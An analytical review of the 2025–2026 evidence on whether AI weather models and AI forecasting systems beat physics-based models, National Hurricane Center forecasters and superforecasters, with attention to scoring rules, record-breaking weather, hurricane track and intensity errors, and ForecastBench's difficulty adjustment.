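With a record of 39°C, a forecast of 38°C followed by an observed 40°C is a miss and gets a penalty of 1. A forecast of 40°C followed by an observed 38°C is a false alarm and gets a penalty of 1 + 2 = 3, although both forecasts are off by two degrees. In the 100-day example, always forecasting 38°C gets a penalty of 1.1 and always forecasting 41°C gets 9.1, so the ideal forecaster again does better.

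The factor of three arises because the best forecast under this score, as under ordinary squared error, is the average of the possible outcomes. It doesn't reflect any judgment about harm. Forecasting a record therefore improves the expected score only if that average is above the record, much as forecasting a tornado raised Finley's expected accuracy only if a tornado was more likely than not. The score also treats all forecasts below the record alike. Someone who forecast 20°C on all 100 days would also score 1.1, so testers still need an ordinary score beside it.

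As a simpler safeguard, *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) scores models on marginal temperature events as well as heat waves. A model that habitually overpredicts heat should do badly on the marginal events. All the AI models it tested outperformed HRES on these events, but their results on heat waves varied by region.

### Two scores, opposite winners

In October 2026 Biegert and colleagues, now including Zhang, applied several scores to one set of forecasts for 2022. They compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the newer Aurora, scoring all four against the same analysis. HRES generally had the lowest squared error at every lead time when only observed records were scored, which confirms the main finding of Zhang and colleagues. On the threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. Even Pangu-Weather,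 generally the worst model on observed records, often beat HRES on this score.

How often each model forecast a record helps explain the reversal. In the table, frequency bias is the number of records a model forecast divided by the number that occurred. The table pools all lead times from one to ten days.

| Records | Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms | Frequency bias |
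|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, 53 of them correctly, and Aurora forecast 38, 27 of them correctly. HRES correctly forecast 26 more records than Aurora but gave 88 more false alarms. A score restricted to observed records counts the additional correct forecasts but leaves out the false alarms. The threshold-weighted score also counts false alarms and penalizes them heavily. They make up 86% of HRES's total penalty for heat.

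Neither weighting necessarily matches what a user needs. In the cost-loss model, HRES is better for heat if protection costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents, and Aurora is better above that. A city that can cheaply extend the opening hours of its cooling centers would probably prefer HRES if it takes both models' forecasts at face value. It could also learn from past cases to act when Aurora forecasts near-record heat.

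That option depends on how much information Aurora's forecasts contain about coming records. Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted squared error into its parts and found that discrimination was similar for all the models, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the least informative. The models differed mostly in miscalibration, which rose sharply with lead time for HRES. The term "miscalibration" is slightly unfair to HRES, because a single physics-based run doesn't aim to predict the average outcome. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold-weighted squared error arguably favors models trained on squared error, and that the analysis they used as truth slightly favors HRES.

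A threshold-weighted version of the potential CRPS removes the miscalibration by recalibrating every model before scoring. On the 2022 forecasts, HRES did best on this score at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones. In an earlier study, reported in June 2026, Biegert and colleagues found a clearer win for AI on 2020 forecasts, with ERA5 as the truth. In that study, GraphCast beat HRES on records of pressure, temperature, wind and rainfall at every lead time.

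These potential scores are limited for records because the recalibration uses outcomes from the test period, including the records themselves. A recalibration fitted only to the years that define the old record would give any new record a probability of zero, because it can assign probability only to values in the data used to fit it. Every model would then get the same score on records. The June result therefore shows that GraphCast's output contains information about coming records, but a forecaster would need another method to turn that information into a warning.

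### AI ensembles and record heat

Wessel and colleagues argue that GraphCast and HRES should not be compared on single-valued forecasts, because GraphCast estimates an average while HRES describes a possible state of the atmosphere. They instead compared ensembles on heat over land in 2022, using HRES-fc0 as the main ground truth. Comparing ensembles avoids this mismatch and tests Zhang and colleagues' expectation that AI ensembles would also perform poorly on records.

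| Ensemble | Brier skill for heat records, 3 days ahead | Share of heat records above every ensemble member | Records observed ÷ records forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | 0 (reference) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, post-processed | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | **24%** | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The skill falls to about 12% for WeatherNext 2 and 8% for GenCast when the reference is the post-processed ensemble. GenCast's lead over post-processing was 3.5% for temperature in general, so its advantage is larger on records. The two AI ensembles differed significantly from the post-processed one in 279 of 280 comparisons across scores, thresholds and lead times.

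The forecaster's dilemma also applies to the third column of the table, which has the most dramatic-looking result, because it counts only cases where a record occurred. An ensemble with far too much spread would do very well on it. The post-processed ensemble does about as well as WeatherNext 2, partly because it gives records about 39% more probability than their frequency justifies. The 39–45% figures are good evidence that the raw ensemble is too narrow, but not that physics-based forecasting is worse at records. The Brier skill is better evidence for the AI ensembles because it includes the days without records.

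A narrow ensemble can miss an extreme temperature, as happened in London during the July 2022 heatwave. On July 19 the temperature there passed its 1979–2017 record. Four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles had given similar forecasts. As the day approached, the members of the physics-based ensemble converged on temperatures that were too low, and 12 hours ahead every member's forecast was below the actual temperature. GenCast in particular still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. In Brussels on the same day, the AI ensembles at first forecast temperatures that were too high.

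Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, which explains its low error on records. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, so averaging has not smoothed away its extremes. That explanation seems incomplete, because if HRES differed from the other runs only by chance, it would be above their average about half the time, regardless of the weather that followed. HRES was presumably either warmer than the ensemble in those situations or more accurate, perhaps because of its finer grid.

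The AI ensembles led by a smaller margin when scored against station observations. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill for records of 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The AI ensembles completely missed 50% to 52% of these records, compared with 62% to 63% for the raw physics-based ensemble. The stations matter because the gridded datasets often contain different records. ERA5 has 622,799 heat records for 2022 and HRES-fc0 has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles lost some of the comparisons.

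### Wind, cold and larger margins

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind, and to weather far beyond the old record. They tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022 against records from 1979–2021, mainly using ERA5 as the truth. All four beat ECMWF's ensemble on temperature two days ahead, improving the threshold-weighted CRPS by 18% to 34% for heat records and 34% to 41% for cold records. Ten days ahead, the improvements were 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

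The results for wind were more mixed. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and another AI ensemble, U-Cast, were still better than ECMWF's for winds at the old record, but about 5% worse for winds far beyond it.

The threshold-weighted CRPS averages over every case, so the researchers could calculate how much of each lead came from cases with and without a record. WeatherNext 2 led by 21% on heat records two days ahead, and about 99% of that improvement came from giving less probability to records that never happened. That is a real skill, and one that Finley lacked, but a city that wants more warning of actual records would gain little from it. When heat records did occur, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distributions scored 3% worse than those of ECMWF's ensemble. For the other three AI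 ensembles, cases without a record supplied 54% to 58% of the improvement.

To study larger margins, Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold in steps, each a fraction of the year-to-year standard deviation of the month's highest or lowest value at that location. At two standard deviations above the old heat record, the AI ensembles' lead in forecasts made two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%.

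Much of this apparent success at extrapolating comes from the reference, ECMWF's ensemble, which forecast such extreme heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred in ERA5. WeatherNext 2 forecast it only 0.68 times as often as it occurred, and scored worse than the ensemble when it did occur. Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that the thresholds came from ERA5, the dataset the AI models learned from, so part of the growing lead may reflect a mismatch between ERA5's climate and that of ECMWF's model.

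There were also only 28 heat exceedances at this threshold, out of about 4.8 million combinations of place and time, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Cold records give somewhat better evidence. There were 203 exceedances at the same distance beyond the old cold record, and all four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's ensemble in those cases. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS on them was 0.38°C, about half of ECMWF's 0.74°C.

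### What is settled

The 2026 studies agree more than their titles suggest. A score that covers only observed records doesn't show which model is better. Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody should use it as the sole criterion, and Zhang then helped to show that the ranking depends on it. The single-number AI models in these tests also forecast too few records. Someone who takes GraphCast's or Aurora's temperatures at face value will miss most record heat, even if a statistician could extract more information from the same numbers.

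WeatherNext 2 and GenCast gave better probabilities of record heat in 2022 than ECMWF's raw ensemble, and station data confirm this. The result contradicts the expectation that AI ensembles would do worse on records. It covers one year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution.

It is still unclear whether AI models or HRES forecast record winds better. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts and found that the temperature results depended on which dataset served as truth, but HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records with either dataset. That comparison is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. When they kept only wind records that both HRES and an AI model had forecast, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed. Only the June study by Biegert and colleagues included rainfall records.

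None of these studies directly tests whether AI models can extrapolate, because a local record isn't necessarily new to a model trained on the whole globe. London first reached 40°C in 2022, but that temperature is ordinary in southern Spain. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because its training data included similar storms elsewhere. They also cite work in which another machine learning model, FourCastNet, became much better at forecasting tropical cyclones when its training data included them. A more direct test would be to remove the most extreme events worldwide from the training data, retrain the model, and check whether it can still forecast them. Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind.

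## Machine learning weather models against physics-based models and human forecasters

The claim that AI has overtaken weather experts combines two comparisons. The first is between machine learning weather models and physics-based models, which are also software. The second is between machine learning models and human forecasters, who consult both kinds of model before issuing a forecast. Most published tests make the first comparison. The best data for the second come from tropical cyclone forecasts, because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores its official forecasts and the models on the same cases every year.

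### From WeatherBench 1 to WeatherBench 2

Gneiting and colleagues rescored forecasts from WeatherBench 1, a benchmark published in 2020. The forecasts were of temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level in 2017 and 2018, made three days ahead. Physics-based models still clearly beat both machine learning entries, a neural network and a linear regression, under root mean squared error and potential CRPS.

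WeatherBench 2 followed in 2023 with forecasts for 2020, and the ranking reversed. Measured by potential CRPS, GraphCast beat HRES for surface pressure, temperature and wind at all five lead times tested, from one to ten days. Both models started from ECMWF's operational analysis, which also served as the ground truth. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature.

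The first benchmark covered only the upper air, and the second added surface weather. But both included HRES, and Biegert and colleagues note that its one or two updates a year usually bring only slight gains, so most of the change must have come from the machine learning models. GraphCast was trained on four decades of ERA5 data with a grid spacing of about 28 km and 37 vertical levels, far more detail than the early entries used.

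GraphCast's win concerns the information in single forecasts. Its lead over Pangu-Weather disappeared when Brenowitz and colleagues combined each model's runs into lagged ensembles.

### Ensembles against ensembles

Weather services rely on ensembles for probabilities, so the more useful comparison is between an AI ensemble and a physics-based one. Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast are the most thoroughly tested AI ensembles. ECMWF has run its own, the AIFS ensemble, since July 2025. A recent result for the AIFS ensemble comes from a single storm, Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an analysis by the company HurriLab, which used the energy score, a measure that extends the CRPS to positions on a map.

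| AI ensemble | Reference | Truth | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | HRES-fc0 | Land temperature in 2022, 3 days ahead | CRPS 25% lower (better) |
| GenCast | The same | HRES-fc0 | The same | CRPS 17% lower |
| U-Cast | The same | HRES-fc0 | Land temperature in 2022, 2 days ahead | CRPS 43% higher (worse) |
| AIFS ensemble | The same | Track of Isaias, preliminary | One hurricane in 2026 | Better "by a wide margin" |

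U-Cast beats the same reference when both are scored against ERA5, so its row mostly shows how much the choice of truth data matters for surface temperature. Google's two leads also shrink to 13% and 3.5% against a post-processed reference. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that every AI ensemble's advantage on record-breaking weather narrowed as forecasts reached further ahead.

A global average also does not show where a system does badly. Wessel and colleagues found the largest improvements in mountainous regions. WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's raw ensemble almost everywhere, but not in western Central Africa. GenCast did worse than the raw ensemble over parts of Central Africa and South America, and towards the poles. A weather service in one of those places should test the model over its own territory before switching.

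For extreme heat, both systems' advantage over ECMWF's ensemble was also consistently larger in forecasts for times when most land was in daylight than in forecasts for times when it was dark. The advantage was about 30% at 12 hours ahead and 14% to 18% at five days, so a developer could roughly double the advantage it reports by choosing the shorter range.

### Beyond ten days

A lead over a physics-based model means little once neither model can beat climatology, the average for each place and time of year. Gneiting and colleagues also compared GraphCast with this baseline. Its advantage disappeared after seven to ten days for surface temperature and wind, but sometimes lasted longer for pressure, particularly in the tropics.

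These limits apply to single-valued forecasts for a particular time. Forecasts for later weeks usually give probabilities for weekly averages, which are somewhat more predictable. ECMWF runs a live competition for such forecasts, the AI Weather Quest, covering the third and fourth weeks ahead. Teams give the probability that the week's weather will fall into each fifth of the climatological distribution, and a forecast based only on climatology would assign 20% to each.

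Suppose a team correctly works out that the warmest fifth has a 30% chance this time and each of the others 17.5%. The ranked probability score, a relative of the CRPS for ordered categories, adds up the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities. It would average 0.831 for the team and 0.850 for climatology, a skill of 2%. A second team that finds the same signal but forecasts 60% for the warmest fifth and 10% for each of the others would average 1.000, a skill of −18%. Any forecast above 40% for the warmest fifth, with the rest split evenly, would score worse than climatology on average.

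A team with real information can therefore rank below climatology, a table of past averages, just by being slightly overconfident. The top-ranked team hasn't necessarily shown skill, because when many teams enter, one may beat climatology for a season by luck.

### Hurricane tracks in 2025

The 2025 season was the first for Google DeepMind's hurricane model. Cangialosi and colleagues compared its ensemble average with the NHC's official forecasts and CLIPER, which uses only climatology and persistence. Errors are in nautical miles, and each row covers the same cases for all three.

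| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | CLIPER | Official | DeepMind | DeepMind's error against the official one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 170 | 88.8 | 31.1 | **26.4** | 15% lower |
| Atlantic, 48 hours | 135 | 191.0 | 49.2 | **41.4** | 16% lower |
| Atlantic, 72 hours | 103 | 293.5 | 81.4 | **66.5** | 18% lower |
| Atlantic, 96 hours | 78 | 377.2 | 113.9 | **111.7** | 2% lower |
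| Atlantic, 120 hours | 59 | 428.8 | **168.5** | 173.1 | 3% higher |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 157 | 71.6 | **27.3** | 27.5 | 1% higher |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | 116 | 149.0 | 41.1 | **38.7** | 6% lower |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 87 | 230.9 | 52.6 | **45.3** | 14% lower |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 hours | 66 | 323.2 | 77.8 | **56.7** | 27% lower |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 49 | 403.7 | 111.9 | **87.3** | 22% lower |

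Cangialosi and colleagues call DeepMind's lead in the Atlantic slight. It does look slight when measured as they measure it, by skill against CLIPER. At 48 hours, the official forecast had 74% skill and DeepMind had 78%. But DeepMind's error at that range was 16% smaller than the official forecast's. This figure seems more relevant to whether the model beat the experts, because it uses the experts as the reference.

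The table uses the version of the model that forecasters could have seen before issuing their own forecasts. Copying it every time would have given them smaller track errors in most rows. Nobody could have known that in advance, since the model had no earlier live seasons to judge it by.

Luck could account for part of this pattern. In the Atlantic, the model's lead was large at one to three days and disappeared at five, while in the eastern Pacific it was absent at one day and largest at four. If the model were generally better at long range, its lead should have appeared there in both basins. The forecasts are also far from independent. They start six hours apart, so the 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic amount to only about 15 days of starting times, from a few long-lived storms. With the two basins combined, DeepMind's error was 8% lower than the official forecast's at one day, 17%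 lower at three days and 6% lower at five.

Headlines about the model can differ greatly depending on what it is compared with. Its error on the same 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts compares with others as follows.

| Compared with | Its error, nautical miles | DeepMind's error (173.1) |
|---|---|---|
| The main American global model | 362.3 | 52% lower |
| The average of the American ensemble | 192.3 | 10% lower |
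| ECMWF's physics-based model | 174.5 | 1% lower |
| The NHC's official forecast | 168.5 | 3% higher |
| HCCA, a weighted and bias-corrected combination of models | 162.4 | 7% higher |

The first row compares an ensemble average with a single run, which has a larger expected error simply because it isn't averaged. The second row compares the same two developers' systems more fairly.

### The 2026 season so far

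DeepMind's model led again in 2026. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled preliminary scores through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. According to Local 10, the model's track errors at five days were as much as 30% below those of the official forecasts. In mid-October Lowry reported that the model was still ahead.

These scores combine the basins. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts 10 named storms in the Atlantic, only one of which became a hurricane, and a record number in the Pacific. The 30% figure therefore probably reflects mostly Pacific storms, for which the model already had a large long-range lead in 2025. It adds little evidence about five-day forecasts in the Atlantic.

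The one Atlantic hurricane was Isaias. Three days ahead, DeepMind's ensemble forecast the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the United States put landfall at least a day too late and too far west. A day's error is serious for people deciding when to evacuate. But one storm is little evidence of how the systems rank in general, and the physics-based ensembles' track errors for Isaias were more than double their five-year average.

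Even so, both seasons were live tests, and the NHC's scoring rules existed before the model did.

### Hurricane intensity

The results for intensity, a storm's maximum sustained wind, are less favorable to AI. The reference is the NHC's climatology-and-persistence model for intensity, and errors for 2025 are in knots.

| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | Climatology and persistence | Official | DeepMind |
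|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 174 | 13.7 | **9.3** | 9.4 |
| Atlantic, 72 hours | 104 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 59 | 37.3 | **20.4** | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 157 | 11.7 | **7.9** | 8.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 87 | 19.3 | **10.5** | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 49 | 24.3 | **14.2** | 16.7 |

DeepMind's forecasts and the official ones were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, with DeepMind slightly ahead at lead times of 36 to 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's errors were 8% to 27% larger than the official ones at every lead time. Local 10 describes the two as level again in the first part of the 2026 season, when the HCCA combination did best.

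Equal performance is still a big improvement on earlier AI models. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) scored four general-purpose models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, on more than 1,200 forecasts from the 2023 season. Their track errors were comparable to those of the official forecasts. Their intensity errors were significantly larger at every lead time from 12 to 168 hours, and even exceeded those of a forecast based on climatology and persistence. The models nearly always underestimated the storms' intensity.

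Training on squared error helps explain this. Suppose a storm is certain to have winds of 100 knots in its core and 40 knots around it, and the core is equally likely to be over either of two places. Forecasting 70 knots at both places minimizes the expected squared error, but it makes the strongest wind 30 knots too low, even though the storm's intensity was certain. Track forecasts are affected much less, because the centre of a smoothed storm can still be in the right place.

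Machine learning models also forecast the tracks of storms outside the tropics better than their intensity. Hodges, Hunt and Volonté tracked over 1,000 midlatitude cyclones in seven machine learning models during the winter of 2023–2024. The tracks were about as accurate as those of ECMWF's physics-based forecast out to ten days, but the models made the storms too weak, with central pressures off by more than 5 hPa at the longest range.

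Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 ECMWF's own AI model had lower track errors than the NHC's official forecasts, but its intensity forecasts had essentially no skill. ECMWF's physics-based model was no better on intensity. In the eastern Pacific, its 24-hour intensity error was 12.6 knots, compared with 11.7 for climatology and persistence. An AI model could therefore beat ECMWF's on hurricane intensity and still be no better than climatology and persistence.

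One way to repair the weakness is to train on a database of past tropical cyclones as well as on global analyses, as Google did for its WeatherNext Cyclones system. The developers' summary, reproduced in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, reports an average lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading operational models for track, intensity and size, on storms from 2023 to 2025. That comparison did not include human forecasters.

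The other way is to correct the output afterwards, as *AIFS-TC* (2026) does for ECMWF's AI model. A correction ECMWF introduced in August 2026 cut the model's intensity error by a factor of three in backtests on the 2025 storms, according to Local 10. So far the correction applies only to the model's single run, so the ensemble probably still underestimates hurricane intensity.

### What human forecasters add

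The reference for measuring what forecasters add is the model guidance they start from, not CLIPER. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the NHC's official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the three best combinations of models. Measured by average track error alone, the forecasters therefore added roughly nothing to the best automatic combination.

In 2025 NHC forecasters did better. Their Atlantic track errors were up to 7% lower than HCCA's through four days, though 4% higher at five. Their errors were also 11% to 18% lower than those of TVCA, an average of several models. Some of this gain may have come from AI models, which the National Weather Service reports NHC forecasters began using as guidance that season. To separate the forecasters' contribution from the AI's, the NHC would need to record what forecasters would have issued before seeing the AI guidance.

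Forecasters also avoid large changes from one forecast to the next, because emergency managers can't easily reverse an evacuation order. Average error doesn't measure this consistency. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts four and five days ahead were more consistent than the individual models and model combinations in the NHC's comparison, which didn't include DeepMind's model.

Forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, illustrate the trade-off between low track error and consistency. DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track errors, but its forecasts jumped around while the official track shifted gradually east. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner and had steadier timing.

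Local 10 writes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. A contest scored only on track error therefore measures only part of what the forecasters were trying to do. It is still informative, but it can't establish which forecast an emergency manager should prefer. For that, testers would need to assign a cost to changing plans, much as they would for false alarms in the cost-loss model.

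Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is the other area where forecasters seem to help. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had lower errors than the models at nearly every lead time when a storm was intensifying rapidly or forecast to do so. Including storms that were only forecast to intensify rapidly is important because it keeps false alarms in the sample. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were among the best up to 36 hours ahead but were less accurate than some model combinations and regional hurricane models at longer lead times, though the samples were small.

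The NHC also reports that its forecasters predicted a larger share of rapid intensification than the models did, and had a higher critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. This second result covers only storms that intensified rapidly, so the forecaster's dilemma makes it weaker evidence than the first.

Both results mostly predate DeepMind's model and may not hold against it. The NHC attributes the large Atlantic intensity errors of 2025 mainly to a high share of rapid intensification, as 23 episodes made up about 10% of all forecasts. DeepMind's model matched the official forecasts over much of that season, which suggests it was not far behind them on those cases.

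The forecasters could have a larger average error than DeepMind's model in every comparison and still be worth employing if combining the official forecast with DeepMind's improves on DeepMind's alone. An encompassing test checks for this. The two forecasts behaved differently for Lowell, which suggests that combining them might help, but one storm is not enough evidence to decide how much weight to give each.

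### Dependence on physics-based models

Most machine learning models still start each forecast from an analysis that a physics-based model helped to produce. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are only now emerging. The training data, mostly the ERA5 reanalysis, also depend on a physics-based model.

When GraphCast and HRES start from the same analysis, their scores measure only how well each turns that analysis into a forecast. GraphCast scored better in 2020. The comparison can't show how well GraphCast would do if ECMWF stopped running its physics-based system, because GraphCast would then need another source for its starting state. The claim that AI forecasts cost almost nothing also leaves out the analysis. A ten-day forecast takes minutes on one chip, but someone else has already paid to produce the analysis it starts from.

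The dependence is now mutual. NHC forecasters consult AI models, and automatic combinations of models may include them. If the official forecasts improve over the next few years, the improvement will be partly due to AI, so a shrinking gap between official forecasts and AI models won't show that people have caught up unaided.

### Claims that pass and fail

| Claim | Verdict | Reason or conditions |
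|---|---|---|
| A GraphCast forecast contained more information than an HRES forecast about surface pressure, temperature and wind in 2020 | Passes | Same starting analysis, same correction, lead times of one to ten days |
| WeatherNext 2 gave better temperature probabilities over land than ECMWF's ensemble in 2022 | Passes | The lead holds with either gridded dataset as truth, and against a post-processed reference |
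| AI ensembles beat physics-based ensembles | Passes with conditions | It depends on the system, the variable, the region and the truth |
| AI is better at forecasting record-breaking weather | Passes with conditions | It holds for the probability of record heat in 2022; record wind is unsettled |
| DeepMind's model forecasts tropical cyclone tracks better than the NHC | Passes with conditions | It led in two live seasons, but not at every lead time in 2025, and the 2026 scores are preliminary |
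| DeepMind's model forecasts tropical cyclone intensity better than the NHC | Fails | In 2025 it was level in the Atlantic and behind in the eastern Pacific |
| GraphCast gives useful forecasts of daily surface temperature beyond ten days | Fails | Its skill over seasonal climatology has gone by then |
| AI can replace physics-based models | Fails | Most AI models need them for starting conditions and training data |
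| AI has made human forecasters unnecessary | Fails | No test here scored warnings issued without them, and average error omits consistency |
| AI has overtaken weather experts | Fails as worded | It names no system, experts, variable, lead time or score |

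## AI systems against superforecasters on world events

People who forecast elections, wars and interest rates find it harder to prove their skill than weather forecasters do, because they answer dozens or hundreds of questions instead of thousands, and some questions take months to resolve. The evidence on whether AI has caught up with the best of these human forecasters comes from backtests, a live benchmark on which people and AI systems answered different questions, and live tournaments in which they answered the same ones.

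### The 2024 claims

In 2024 Phan and colleagues claimed superhuman forecasting for a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They tested it on 177 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. The system's Brier score was 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd's pooled forecast.

That lead is 1.9% of the crowd's error. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over 177 questions would have a standard error of 0.0075, about four times the lead. Reliably detecting a true lead this small would take about 24,000 independent questions.

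Even the system's small lead depended on recalibrating its forecasts but not the crowd's. Its raw forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. Phan and colleagues improved them with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by one fitted number and adds another.

All 177 questions had also resolved before the test, so their outcomes could have leaked into the forecasts. A language model's training text may extend past its official cutoff date. The system also searched the web for news, and search engines sometimes give a page the wrong date, which lets later articles through a date filter. Leaked answers to just four average questions would have lowered the system's error by about 0.002, more than its whole lead. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecasting system, reported informally that the result didn't replicate on a different set of questions.

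A later system, the AIA Forecaster, was tested more carefully. Its developers reported a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast, again on resolved questions, and they found leakage in 1.65% of search results. Even this low rate could affect many forecasts, because each can draw on many results. If each forecast used 20 results and leaks were independent, 28% of forecasts would have had access to at least one leak. The developers also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of market prices.

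### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates and data series such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half, "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as the event's probability. ForecastBench treats crowd forecasts from platforms like Metaculus the same way.

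ForecastBench's human reference is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered a set of questions in a single round in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. As Dominus points out, those 57 count as much as 521 dataset questions, because the overall score is a plain average of the market and dataset scores.

Newer AI systems answer different questions than earlier systems did, and these may be easier or harder, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. Dataset questions have no market price, so it uses a regression to estimate their difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters who answered them.

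The regression needs some forecasters who answered both sets of questions, so that it can link one set to the other. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and a new AI system scores 0.12 on the 2026 ones, where lower is better. An older model answered both sets and scored 0.15 and 0.19. If its ability hasn't changed, the newer questions are harder by 0.04, and the new system is 0.02 ahead of the superforecasters. But the older model's knowledge was two years further out of date when it answered the 2026 questions. If that explains 0.03 of the 0.04, the newer questions are only 0.01 harder, and the new system is 0.01 behind the superforecasters.

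To limit this error, the institute drops models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Almost no model then links 2024 directly to 2026, so comparing the two years requires a chain of models, and each link adds uncertainty. The method still seems much better than no adjustment. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, the adjusted ranking had a 0.91 correlation with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

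### The claim of likely parity

Superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A linear extrapolation of the trend put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

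The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, a few months ahead of that central estimate. It was responding to Astral Codex Ten's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which concluded, more mildly than its title suggests, that the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart. The leading system on ForecastBench, built by the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent and relevant information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

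Cassi's system had also become the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considered this significant because those questions often require judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up past frequencies, which suits a language model.

The institute attached substantial caveats to the comparison. It had last collected superforecasts in 2024, and it called the comparison a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The ranking could change as more questions resolved, and the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Earlier changes on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, justify that caution. Four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but only one still did in April.

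### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters and owns the trademark on "Superforecaster", disputed the claim within days. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its main factual points are easy to check, and the institute had conceded several of them.

The most serious problem is that the newer models and the superforecasters have no questions in common, which the institute confirms in a statement quoted in Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for question difficulty.

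Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that continually improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The age of the forecasts matters less than it seems, since there is no obvious reason for human judgment to have improved much in two years, but the tools people use have improved. A superforecaster in 2026 can ask an AI system for research, and the 2024 scores don't measure how much that helps.

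In 2024, the superforecasters also worked under different conditions than they do for clients. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, they faced many questions under severe time pressure, did not work in teams and did not update their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, while even a small client project typically has 16 or more. These differences limit the claim but don't refute it. Cassi's system may have matched the median of superforecasters who each answered once, but a team with weeks to revise its forecasts would be a stronger benchmark.

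Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test much judgment. One of the institute's examples was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is effectively a dataset question.

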